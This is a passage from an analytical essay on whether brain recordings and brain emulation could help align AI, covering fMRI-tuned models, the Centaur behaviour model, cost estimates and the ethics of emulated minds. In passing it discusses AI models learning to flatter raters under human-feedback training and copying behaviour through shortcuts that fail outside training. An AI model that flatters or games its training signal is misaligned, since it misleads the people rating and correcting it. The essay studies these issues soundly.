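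For Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, predictions of new recordings from the late language regions improved by about 30%. Whisper showed no significant gain there, and none of the models improved for the auditory cortex. All three got better at recognising speech and at identifying words, speech sounds and types of sentence. Their later layers also organised words more by meaning and less by sound, so that "divine" moved closer to "god" relative to "divide". Neither training on scrambled recordings nor further training on the stories alone helped with these tasks, so the match between story and brain seems to matter. The gains are impressive given that the stories added less than 0.7% to the audio on which Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT had originally trained.

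Another control suggests that text could supply some of the same benefit. Moussa and colleagues tuned the speech models to the internal activity of two text models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, instead of brain recordings. This helped with the two tasks on which brain recordings had given the largest gains. The text models had learned from human writing, which is a record of behaviour.

None of these gains concerned values. The closest task was recognising emotion in a voice, where one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. This is to be expected, because the participants listened to stories in a scanner without making any choices, and most of the data came from language regions.

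### Scans of people making moral judgments

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried the method on recordings much closer to what alignment needs. Their data came from an fMRI study in which people read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions, including accidental harm, and rated each action from 1 to 4. Karpov and colleagues trained four language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions during these scenarios. They also trained the models on ETHICS, a collection of questions about right and wrong with human answers. They trained some copies on ETHICS alone, so their experiment directly compares training on behaviour with training on behaviour plus brain data.

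| Model | ETHICS only | ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

These are average scores on the common-sense part of ETHICS. They varied so much between runs that the differences mean little, especially for DeBERTa, which had only three runs in one condition and nine in the other. Karpov and colleagues concluded that the scans added no consistent benefit. The tuned models didn't even predict new scans significantly better. For DeBERTa, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity went from 0.271 to 0.273. The models also predicted activity no better in regions linked to moral reasoning than in visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control.

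The failure is weak evidence against the idea. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data, and the models were small even for 2024, with fewer than a billion parameters. Success would also have been limited evidence for the idea, because a higher score on ETHICS means that a model is better at predicting which actions people call wrong, and patients with vmPFC damage can often do that too.

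### Behaviour as evidence about the whole brain

A decision draws on much of the brain, so a record of it contains some information about the person's memories, habits, fears and sympathies, all mixed together. Koenigs and colleagues found that patients with vmPFC damage answered written dilemmas differently, on average, from other people. A recording from the patients' visual cortex would probably have been much less useful for telling the two groups apart, even if it covered thousands of neurons.

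AI developers already rely heavily on human behaviour. Language models learn first from human writing. In a later stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A drawback of writing is that it records what people say more fully than what they do.

Psychology experiments record what people choose, usually in very simple situations. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 160 of them into a dataset called Psych-101, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, every choice and every result. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and named the result Centaur. The fine-tuning added 0.15% more parameters and took about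 five days on one chip.

The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored the model by the average negative log-likelihood of the choices these people made:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(\text{actual choice})$$

The scores are negative log-likelihoods (NLL), so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56. The typical probability assigned to the choice a person made, $e^{-\text{NLL}}$, was about 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama, and 57% for the psychologists' models.

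Centaur also predicted choices well in some experiments that were missing from its training data. In one, a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and in another, a choice between two options became a choice among three. Binz and colleagues also report good results on a moral decision-making experiment, which is the most closely related to values of all their tests.

Training on behaviour also made the network's internal activity more like the brain's. Binz and colleagues used the activity inside Centaur and Llama to predict fMRI scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a task about learning from reward. Centaur's activity predicted the scans consistently better, although Centaur had never been trained on brain recordings. Karpov and colleagues had trained on recordings directly and got no significant improvement. Centaur's result shows that developers don't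 necessarily need brain data to make a network more brain-like. It doesn't show that training on behaviour works better than training on recordings, because the two studies used different tasks and models of very different sizes.

### Predicting choices and making them

Several critics argue that Centaur predicts people's choices without making choices the way people do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four tasks after deleting the instructions or replacing them with an instruction to always answer "J". In both cases, Centaur predicted people better than the psychologists' models. On two of the tasks, it did so even when Liu and Ding left only the sequence of keys the person had pressed. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut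 that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the same concern in its title.

The test with the false order is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because Centaur's input showed that the person had been pressing other keys all along. A good model should therefore have predicted that they would keep ignoring the order. The test with only the keys is stronger evidence, but Centaur did better with the full text than without it, so it evidently uses some of the text besides the keys.

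Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious problem in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. A model can predict a person's choices well but choose badly itself. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for the first 50 turns, and the other does for the next 50. A player notices the change and switches machines once in the 100 turns. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 turns after the first. But if the model plays the game itself, it will never switch.

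When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting choices, which here came from a simple learning model rather than from people. On a card-sorting test that was new to it, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

In another task, players choose freely between two slot machines either once or six times. People explore more when they have six choices, because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this effect, whereas Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored much as people do in the same task. Binz and colleagues compared total winnings and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the better machine was chosen as the game went on, so Centaur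 may well resemble people on the first two measures but not on the third.

How much the difference between predicting and acting matters for alignment depends on the system's job. If the system warns a developer about plans people would object to, it only has to predict those objections. An agent has to continue from its own earlier actions, without a person's choices to correct it, so small errors can build up.

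Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any sufficiently regular data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching human outputs shows a system is humanlike only if one accepts functionalism, the view that what a system does matters more than what it is made of. It says Centaur's makers assume this view without defending it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the dataset but disputes that the model contributes to a theory of the mind.

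These objections matter a lot to psychologists, who want to know how people think. They matter less for safety, because a system that behaved like a decent person in every situation would be good enough whatever went on inside it. But no test covers every situation, and systems that work differently are likely to behave differently somewhere. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* offers some evidence of this, reporting that Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

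*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports a more favourable result. AI agents developed psychological theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that such theories can generalise to humans. Centaur therefore seems to capture something real about how people choose between options, even if it is an unreliable substitute for a person.

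Centaur also learned to predict both good and bad choices. If a player in an economic game cheats, the training rewards Centaur for predicting the cheating. Developers who want good judgment from behavioural data still have to decide whose behaviour an AI should copy, or ask people which of its answers they approve of.

### What recordings would have to add

Brain data is worth collecting for alignment only if it adds something about values that behaviour doesn't already provide. Let $V$ be what a person values, $B$ the available record of their behaviour and $N$ a recording from some brain region. Writing $H$ for the uncertainty that remains about $V$, the recording helps only if

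$$H(V \mid B) - H(V \mid B, N) > 0$$

Speech models that understand sentences better don't meet this condition, because comprehension isn't in $V$. A recording from the valuation system doesn't meet it either if it only lets researchers predict a choice they have already observed.

Some brain recordings could probably tell an AI more about what a person values than behaviour alone, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour doesn't settle what someone values. Suppose a woman is paid to rate an AI's answers. She approves of one because she thinks it is right, and of another because it flatters her or because she wants to go home. She gives both the same rating, so training rewards the AI equally for accuracy and for flattery. If a recording could distinguish her reasons, developers could reward only the answers she approved because she thought they were right.

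Mineault and colleagues make a broader case based on *process supervision*, which means training a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as on the answer. If two mistakes in an algebra problem cancel out, a teacher who marks only the answer will reward them. Process supervision has improved mathematical reasoning in language models. Mineault and colleagues point out that a network can copy human behaviour through a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar situations, which is close to what Liu and Ding suspect of Centaur. Brain activity reflects the process behind a decision, so training on it might make such shortcuts less likely.

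They expect this to help most where people can't easily label or explain what they are doing, as in moral judgment, social intuition or a driver's reflexes. It might also help where the inner state matters more than the behaviour, as with malice or flattery. In one version of the proposal, a language model would predict human brain activity before writing each piece of text and base the text on that prediction, much as current models write out their reasoning before they answer.

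People can reveal quite a lot about their thinking without a brain scanner. Researchers have asked people which of three pictures is the odd one out, how confident they are in a label, and which parts of an image they need to recognise it. In one study that Mineault and colleagues describe, people clicked on the important parts of images, and researchers trained vision networks to attend to the same places. The networks relied less on fragile details, resisted some adversarial attacks better and matched neurons in the inferotemporal cortex more closely. Collecting clicks also costs far less than recording with electrodes. The equivalent for moral judgment would be to ask people why they reached a judgment, how sure they are and what would change their minds.

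Reports like these fail when people don't know their own reasons or don't want to reveal them. That gives brain recordings a real but fairly narrow role, which recordings from sensory or language regions seem unlikely to fill. Filling it is also difficult in practice, because to learn what flattery looks like in a brain, researchers first need cases in which they know that flattery worked. They could create such cases in the laboratory, but the pattern might differ outside it.

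### Noise, money and hours

If behaviour and brain data carry the same information, the cheaper one is the better choice for training. Mineault and colleagues compared how many bits of information each can carry per second. One bit is enough to tell apart two equally likely options. The figures for brain data are among the best they found for each recording method.

| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
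| Speech | 39 |
| Many other kinds of behaviour | At most 10 |
| Implanted electrodes (decoding speech) | 13.3 |
| fMRI (decoding text) | 7.0 |
| Electrodes on the scalp (free spelling) | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound (intended movement) | 0.09 |

Mineault and colleagues treat 10 bits per second as the rate that brain recordings need to beat, and implanted electrodes can reach it. fMRI comes fairly close, but it needs special rooms, technicians and coolant, so they see it mainly as a way to test the idea. They think ultrasound could improve greatly by imaging more of the brain at once.

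The comparison probably overrates brain data. Most of these rates measure how fast a computer can work out which words, letters or pictures a person has in mind, which the person could usually have typed. The rate for anything the person couldn't or wouldn't have typed may be far lower.

Noise makes this worse. Suppose flattery shifts the recorded signal by only a fifth of the signal's standard deviation across judgments, and the variation follows a bell curve. A detector that is equally accurate on both kinds of approval will then classify 54% of single judgments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If 20% of the woman's approvals are due to flattery, a positive result raises the probability that flattery caused a given approval from 20% to about 23%.

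An AI can learn from unreliable labels if it has enough of them. For estimating how common something is, $n$ labels that are right with probability $p$ give roughly as much information as $(2p-1)^2 n$ perfect ones. If $p = 0.54$, it takes about 160 noisy labels to match one perfect label. If a moral judgment takes half a minute, ten hours in a scanner yields 1,200 noisy labels, which match about eight perfect ones. A signal that faint would be very expensive to use, but the 0.54 is an invented figure, and recordings from electrodes in the valuation system might be much clearer.

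Longer recordings help researchers learn how a particular brain's activity corresponds to activity in a network. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend scanning a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. One project has recorded people watching about 50 hours of the sitcom *Friends*, and early results suggest gains for audio models similar to those from podcast stories. Moral judgment is harder to record at such length because people can listen to new stories for weeks, but may well stop taking trolley problems seriously after hundreds of them.

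Games might hold participants' attention longer. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording people's brain activity while they play games that involve cooperation and ethical choices, such as Diplomacy, in which players make alliances and often betray them. In 2024 they knew of nobody who had fine-tuned an AI on brain recordings of people playing games. A fair trial would train one copy of a network on the players' moves and messages and on recordings from their valuation systems. A second copy would get the moves and messages without the recordings, plus as many extra games as the money spent on scanning could have bought. The researchers would then compare how well each copy predicted which promises new players would keep.

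## Capability gains, timing and the cost of allowing only isolated regions

If brain data helps to train AI, it may make AI more capable as well as better behaved. A developer who finds that recordings from the valuation system improve a network's judgment of promises will presumably also try recordings from the hippocampus to improve its memory. Some people who worry about AI would therefore prefer that nobody copy any of the brain unless they could be sure of copying all of it. Others would allow models of isolated regions and forbid emulations of whole people. These positions are nearly opposite because the first group fears giving AI developers new methods, while the second fears creating a mind that can suffer.

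### How copying the brain could speed up AI

Bostrom worried that emulation research would produce neuromorphic AI before it produced an emulation. As 80,000 Hours explains, good enough scanning and simulation might let people emulate a brain without knowing much neuroscience. But neuroscientists might also learn from the scans how the brain performs some of its functions, and AI developers could then use those methods in systems that don't copy any person's brain. Bostrom thought such systems would be less safe than other kinds of AI because they would lack the human motives that were one of his reasons for favoring emulation, and because developers might get them to work by combining borrowed parts that they only half understood.

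Some opponents of emulation research go further. They argue that it does net harm until it fully succeeds, and that it probably won't fully succeed. In outline:

1. A human emulation has to reproduce many different things, from the brain's wiring to the slow changes behind learning.
2. Some of these are much easier to measure than others, so researchers will reproduce some of them years before the rest.
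3. Part of what they reproduce early will be part of what makes people intelligent, and AI companies will use it.
4. An emulation has a trustworthy person's character only if its builders get nearly everything right.
5. So for most of its course, the research makes AI more capable without producing anyone trustworthy.

Step 2 seems right. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a dead brain can be mapped under a microscope over years, but recording requires living tissue, and in mice light scattering restricts single-cell imaging to roughly the outer 1.5 millimetres. They expect maps of ever larger brains to become feasible while recordings lag far behind. Researchers will therefore have maps of a lot of wiring long before they know how most of it behaves. The opponents expect them to fill such gaps by training the copy, which tends to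 make it more useful without making it more human.

The evidence for step 3 is much thinner. Even the opponents say that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. They say this is because brain emulation hasn't got very far, so there has been little to borrow. That may be true, but then the historical record isn't evidence for or against their view.

Investors are funding the idea that AI can learn from the brain. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the company wants to build brain-inspired AI that needs far less power than language models do. It says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy to process information as a human brain. Flourish's $2.5 billion valuation reflects investors' expectation that it will find something useful in the brain, which may be wrong. But a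 company like this would surely study any good model of a brain region that others published.

Emulation researchers could try to keep the dangerous parts to themselves. A single secret project might complete a human emulation before releasing anything, but it would need many people and many years, and the opponents doubt that it could avoid leaks. Trying to copy the brain without understanding it wouldn't help much either, because a method that copies a whole brain can also copy a small piece, and researchers would need to test it on small pieces first.

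A third option is to copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and omit its learning rules, which are what AI companies would most like to take. Without those rules, the copy couldn't form lasting memories or new concepts, so it would lack most of what would make an emulation valuable. The opponents think it would be about as useful as existing language models.

### Maps and learning rules

How much harm the research does may depend on which part of it people speed up. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which suggests that mapping is the safer part to speed up. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that better methods for mapping the brain's connections would reveal more about its reward and motivation systems than about its learning algorithms, and so would help alignment more than capabilities.

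The reasoning is that the wiring of an adult's cortex mostly reflects what that person has learned. A map of that wiring is like the weights of a trained AI network without the program that trained them. But the hypothalamus and brainstem seem to contain hundreds of small circuits with specific innate functions, and the wiring of such a circuit explains much of what it does.

This is a good reply to fears about mapping, though it has some gaps. AI developers often start from a network someone else trained, without needing to know how it was trained. Recordings and maps from large stretches of cortex might give them a similar head start. But a brain's wiring suits the neurons it connects, and it might be nearly useless to a network of much simpler artificial units.

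Newer maps may also reveal more about learning. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method from the research organisation E11 Bio that both traces neurons and labels proteins. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, the method showed that certain large, complex synapses tend to be similar in size when they are close together on the same branch of a neuron. A synapse's size is related to its strength, which changes with learning, so this pattern is a clue to the learning rule. One clue is far from enough to determine the algorithm, but a map with many such labels would contain more.

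The expected benefits for alignment have also barely begun. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, complain that existing fragments of brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. However, the Allen Institute is leading a project to image up to 10 cubic millimetres, about ten times the volume of MICrONS, of the mouse circuit that runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) and thalamus and back. The map could help some people learn what a mouse values and others build a machine that learns habits as efficiently as a mouse does.

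The opponents of emulation research accept that mapping may be an exception to their argument, and they acknowledge several other possible exceptions. If a company had already extracted the brain's main learning methods, further research would reveal little more, and a race to finish a human emulation might be worth the risk. AI companies might also find partial emulations harder to exploit than the opponents expect.

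Their most important concession for region-level models is that ordinary neuroscience, the source of most models of isolated regions, probably won't produce dangerous partial emulations soon. They worry instead about a programme that sets out to emulate a human, because it has to solve the hard problems that other neuroscientists can leave alone.

### Whether AI still needs the brain

Partial emulations can do little harm if AI developers don't need them. Developers built today's leading systems without a detailed model of any brain region, and if their methods keep working, lessons from the brain may arrive too late to matter. But if progress stalls, the brain's methods could become much more valuable. People learn a language from far fewer words than a language model does, and a developer who had run out of useful text would want to know how they do it.

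Training speech models and image classifiers on brain data has so far brought mostly modest gains in capability, so anyone who fears a large gain has to explain why it hasn't shown up yet. The same experiments are the reason to expect modest benefits to alignment. Someone who thinks brain data will transform alignment needs to explain why it wouldn't also make AI considerably more capable.

A stall would also give emulation researchers more time, so a complete emulation has the best chance of arriving before other advanced AI in the same futures where partial emulations do the most harm. An estimate that treats that chance and that harm as unrelated will weigh them incorrectly.

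### Sensory models and learning models

A sensory digital twin probably carries the least risk of any detailed brain model, because it mostly applies AI methods to the brain rather than the reverse. Machines already recognise objects well, and an AI developer who examined the twin would find familiar kinds of filters and recurrent layers. Better vision can make a weapon more accurate, but it is unlikely to hasten AI that does its own research.

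An emulation most needs models of how synapses change over hours and days to remain the same person, but these models are also the most likely source of a new way for machines to learn. Such a model needn't cover much of the brain. If somebody worked out how a cubic millimetre of cortex learns, and the rest of the cortex learns in roughly the same way, AI developers would have a good part of what they wanted. A hippocampal model that stored a new experience after one exposure might be nearly as useful to them.

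Some parts of a reward-circuit model are more useful for AI capabilities than others. Research on how dopamine changes the striatum is research on a learning method, and AI developers already use close relatives of the reward prediction error. Research on why the hypothalamus treats water or company as rewarding is much less useful for making AI more capable, and someone who wanted to give an AI humane motives would need it.

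How much of the brain a model includes is therefore a poor guide to its risk. A rule that allowed regions but not whole emulations would permit a small model of the cortex's learning rules and forbid the only system that the inheritance argument clearly applies to. If the opponents of emulation research are right that the work does harm until it is complete, a rule against completing it is about the worst available. Someone concerned mainly about capabilities would do better to restrict research on learning rules, whatever the size of the model, and to encourage mapping of the hypothalamus.

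### Costs and dates

How much we lose by forbidding human emulations depends on whether anyone could build one in time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* and about $100 for recent maps of larval zebrafish. The Asimov Press essay, whose author also worked on their report, describes a similar fall in estimates for the mouse. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, expected mapping a whole mouse brain to take up to 17 years. It estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and that paying people to check the traced neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The essay now describes a way to produce the same map in about five years for $100 million.

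The new estimate relies on three advances. A swellable polymer enlarges the tissue about twenty times, so researchers can use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. E11 Bio's protein labels give neurons different colours, which makes them easier to follow. And PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, checking a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. Finishing in five years would require about 170 copies of the tool running day and night, which is feasible, though many things could still go wrong.

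The table extends these figures to humans on the assumption that each human neuron costs as much as a mouse neuron. The last row works backwards from a budget of $1 billion.

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100, as in recent zebrafish maps | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.43, as in the new mouse estimate | $100 million | $123 billion |
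| 1.2 cents | $0.8 million | $1 billion |

The human figures are probably too low, because the human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain but nearly 3,000 times the volume. If cost scales with volume, the middle row comes to almost $290 billion. Other people have estimated that a human scan would cost a few billion dollars or less, but that would require methods far cheaper than those planned for mice. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked 104 neurons.

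Computing power is no longer the main obstacle, at least for a crude simulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. But they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. They also guessed much of the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and a faster computer would not make those guesses more accurate.

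Even with a perfect map of a human brain, builders would lack recordings from most of its cells. Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying worms, fish and flies, where researchers can map a nervous system and record from much of it. They would learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, then apply the same rules to mammals. If this worked, builders could turn a map of a person's brain into a running model without recording from every neuron. They could do the same with a map of any single region, giving them the sort of tool that opponents of emulation research fear.

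The Asimov Press author expects a human emulation "not in the next few years, but likely in the next few decades". The author originally hoped that copying thought and behaviour from human brains would make AI share human values, but is now less certain because AI is developing so fast. Most of the essay's case for emulation concerns science and medicine. For example, researchers could try some psychiatric experiments on a model before trying them on people.

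A few decades may be too long. Bradley and Saad cite a survey published in 2024 in which 2,778 AI researchers gave, in aggregate, an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey one year earlier had put the date 13 years later. An estimate that shifts that much in a year isn't firm, and this one is already old for a fast-moving field. AI could also become dangerous well before it can do every task. Many people who follow AI closely expect it to be transformative within a few years.

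A simple model shows how much the answer depends on this. Suppose that dangerously capable AI has an even chance of existing within $A$ years. No human emulation can arrive for the first $L$ years, and after that there is an even chance of one within a further $E$ years. If the yearly chances are otherwise constant, the probability that the emulation comes first is

$$q = 2^{-L/A} \times \frac{A}{A+E}$$

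The first factor is the chance that AI hasn't arrived by the time an emulation becomes possible, and the second is the chance that the emulation then arrives before AI. With $L = 15$ and $E = 25$, there is an even chance of an emulation within 40 years. The emulation has about a 1% chance of coming first if $A$ is 4, and about a 20% chance if $A$ is 16.

AI may improve the emulation's chances by speeding up the research. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the coming progress in mapping brains. If it halved both $L$ and $E$, the 1% would rise to about 7%. But the formula also counts an emulation that arrives only a week before other AI, which is too little time for an emulated person to do much about it.

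### Emma and the case against whole emulations

Limiting capabilities is a poor reason to forbid whole emulations while permitting models of regions. A better reason is that a whole emulation might suffer. Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, an emulation averaged from thousands of brains, is a good argument for caution about whole minds, though they don't propose a rule about regions.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways Emma's makers might wrong her. They create her for their own purposes and destroy unwanted versions of her. They make her suffer, deceive her, brainwash her and watch her thoughts. They confine her, hold back her abilities and put her to work without fair pay, and she has no say in the rules she lives under. Bradley and Saad add that she may also be vulnerable to harms that no human can undergo or imagine, so nobody would know to look for them.

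It is hard to remove one of these wrongs without adding to another. Saving a backup of every version avoids some of the destruction but leaves more versions to look after. Telling Emma when she is being tested would be more honest, but then her makers couldn't learn how she behaves when she thinks she is free. Asking for her consent doesn't solve the problem either, because the makers shape her values before she can consent to anything, and a yes may only show that the shaping worked.

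This matters even if her makers are unsure that she is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that she is conscious and has moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to an ordinary human's. In the story, one stage of her training lasts about 10 million subjective years. Even at 1%, that is equivalent to subjecting someone who certainly mattered to 100,000 years of such treatment.

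That number depends on very cheap computing. The stage takes just under two years of real time, so if emulations could run at only five times human speed, as the sceptical 2026 memo estimates, reaching it would take about a million copies of Emma running at once. Early emulations would probably be too expensive to mistreat on that scale, but the wrong done to each one would be no smaller.

Emma's makers might reply that a catastrophe for humanity would be worse. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of this reply, because people have often excused atrocities against outsiders by pointing to benefits for their own group. They also distrust a company that says it must cut corners because its rivals will, since every rival can say the same. But they don't claim that aligning such a being could never be justified. Someone who thought emulations would greatly reduce the risk of extinction could reasonably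 accept some risk of wronging a few of them.

A faithful copy of a volunteer would avoid part of the problem. She would remember agreeing to the scan, and if the inheritance argument is right, her makers would have less reason to change her values. They would still need to test her, and the first attempts might go badly. Emma passes through a stage that resembles dreaming or psychosis, and a badly copied volunteer might wake up in a similar state.

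Bradley and Saad apply the same argument to advanced successors of today's AI systems, some of which they think will also deserve moral consideration. A government that banned emulations for this reason would have to explain why it allowed these AI systems. It could reasonably say that an emulation is more likely to be conscious because it copies a conscious brain, but that difference of degree doesn't justify ignoring the other systems.

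It is also unclear how much of a brain a model must include to count as "whole". An isolated model of visual cortex seems very unlikely to suffer, since it has none of the circuits that make things pleasant or unpleasant. It is much harder to judge whether a combined model of someone's prefrontal cortex, striatum and amygdala could suffer. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. This definition is useful for engineers but would be a very poor legal threshold. The cerebellum holds about four-fifths of the neurons, so a company could leave it out, keep nearly everything that a person feels and wants, and still be well under 90%.

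### What a ban would cost

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the parts fit together. Suppose that a human emulation, if it arrived in time, would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points. If it has a 1% chance of arriving in time, forbidding it costs

$$0.01 \times 20 = 0.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

If it has a 20% chance, forbidding it costs 4 points.

Region-level models would remain legal under the ban. Suppose they reduce the risk by 0.5 points, by making perception more reliable and helping people understand how rewards work, but raise it by 0.2 points by making AI more capable, for a net benefit of 0.3 points. The risk reduction lost through the ban is slightly smaller than this if emulation has a 1% chance, but more than thirteen times as large if it has a 20% chance.

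This comparison shows how well region-level models make up for a ban, but it doesn't settle whether to have one. People would get the 0.3 points with or without the ban, unless the ban moved money and researchers into regional work. What matters for the decision is the harm that emulation research would do on its way to a human emulation. Let $q$ be the chance that the emulation arrives in time, $d$ the reduction in risk if it does, and $k$ the extra risk from capabilities that the research gives to AI companies. Leaving aside the interests of the emulations themselves, a ban makes people safer only if

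$$q\,d < k$$

With $d$ at 20 points and $k$ at 1 point, the ban is worthwhile if the emulation has less than a 5% chance of arriving in time.

But $k$ probably changes with $q$. If current AI methods keep working, $q$ might be 1% and $k$ only 0.1 points, because nobody needs the brain's methods. Allowing emulation would then lower the risk by 0.1 points. If current methods stall, $q$ might be 20% and $k$ as high as 3 points. Allowing emulation would then lower the risk by 1 point, compared with 4 points if $k$ is ignored.

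A ban may also change less than these figures imply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Even if the work were allowed, a human emulation would be unlikely without much more money, so the loss from a ban might be only a small part of $q\,d$. If one country banned the work while others continued, the ban would reduce both the benefits and the risks by less.

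Of these quantities, $q$ is the easiest to estimate, because people can track the cost of mapping a neuron and the progress of AI. Nobody knows $d$, which could even be negative. It depends on whether a copy would keep the original's character, whether emulated people could slow or improve the development of other AI, and whether they would use their power well. The reviewer in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggests that an AI might infer human values by studying an emulation. That could increase $d$, but nobody has tried it.

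The harm from region-level models is just as uncertain, though researchers could measure some of it. They could give two networks the same data and computing power, build a published model of a brain region into one of them, and see how much faster that network learned. The possible suffering of emulations is harder to include because there is no agreed way to convert it into percentage points of catastrophic risk.

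A working mouse emulation would probably change these estimates more than any other result. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to set off massive investment in human emulation, which would raise $q$. They also estimate that a mouse brain would need only 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, the capacity of four to seven of the largest current AI chips. If the emulation could learn as a mouse does, many AI developers could afford to take it apart.
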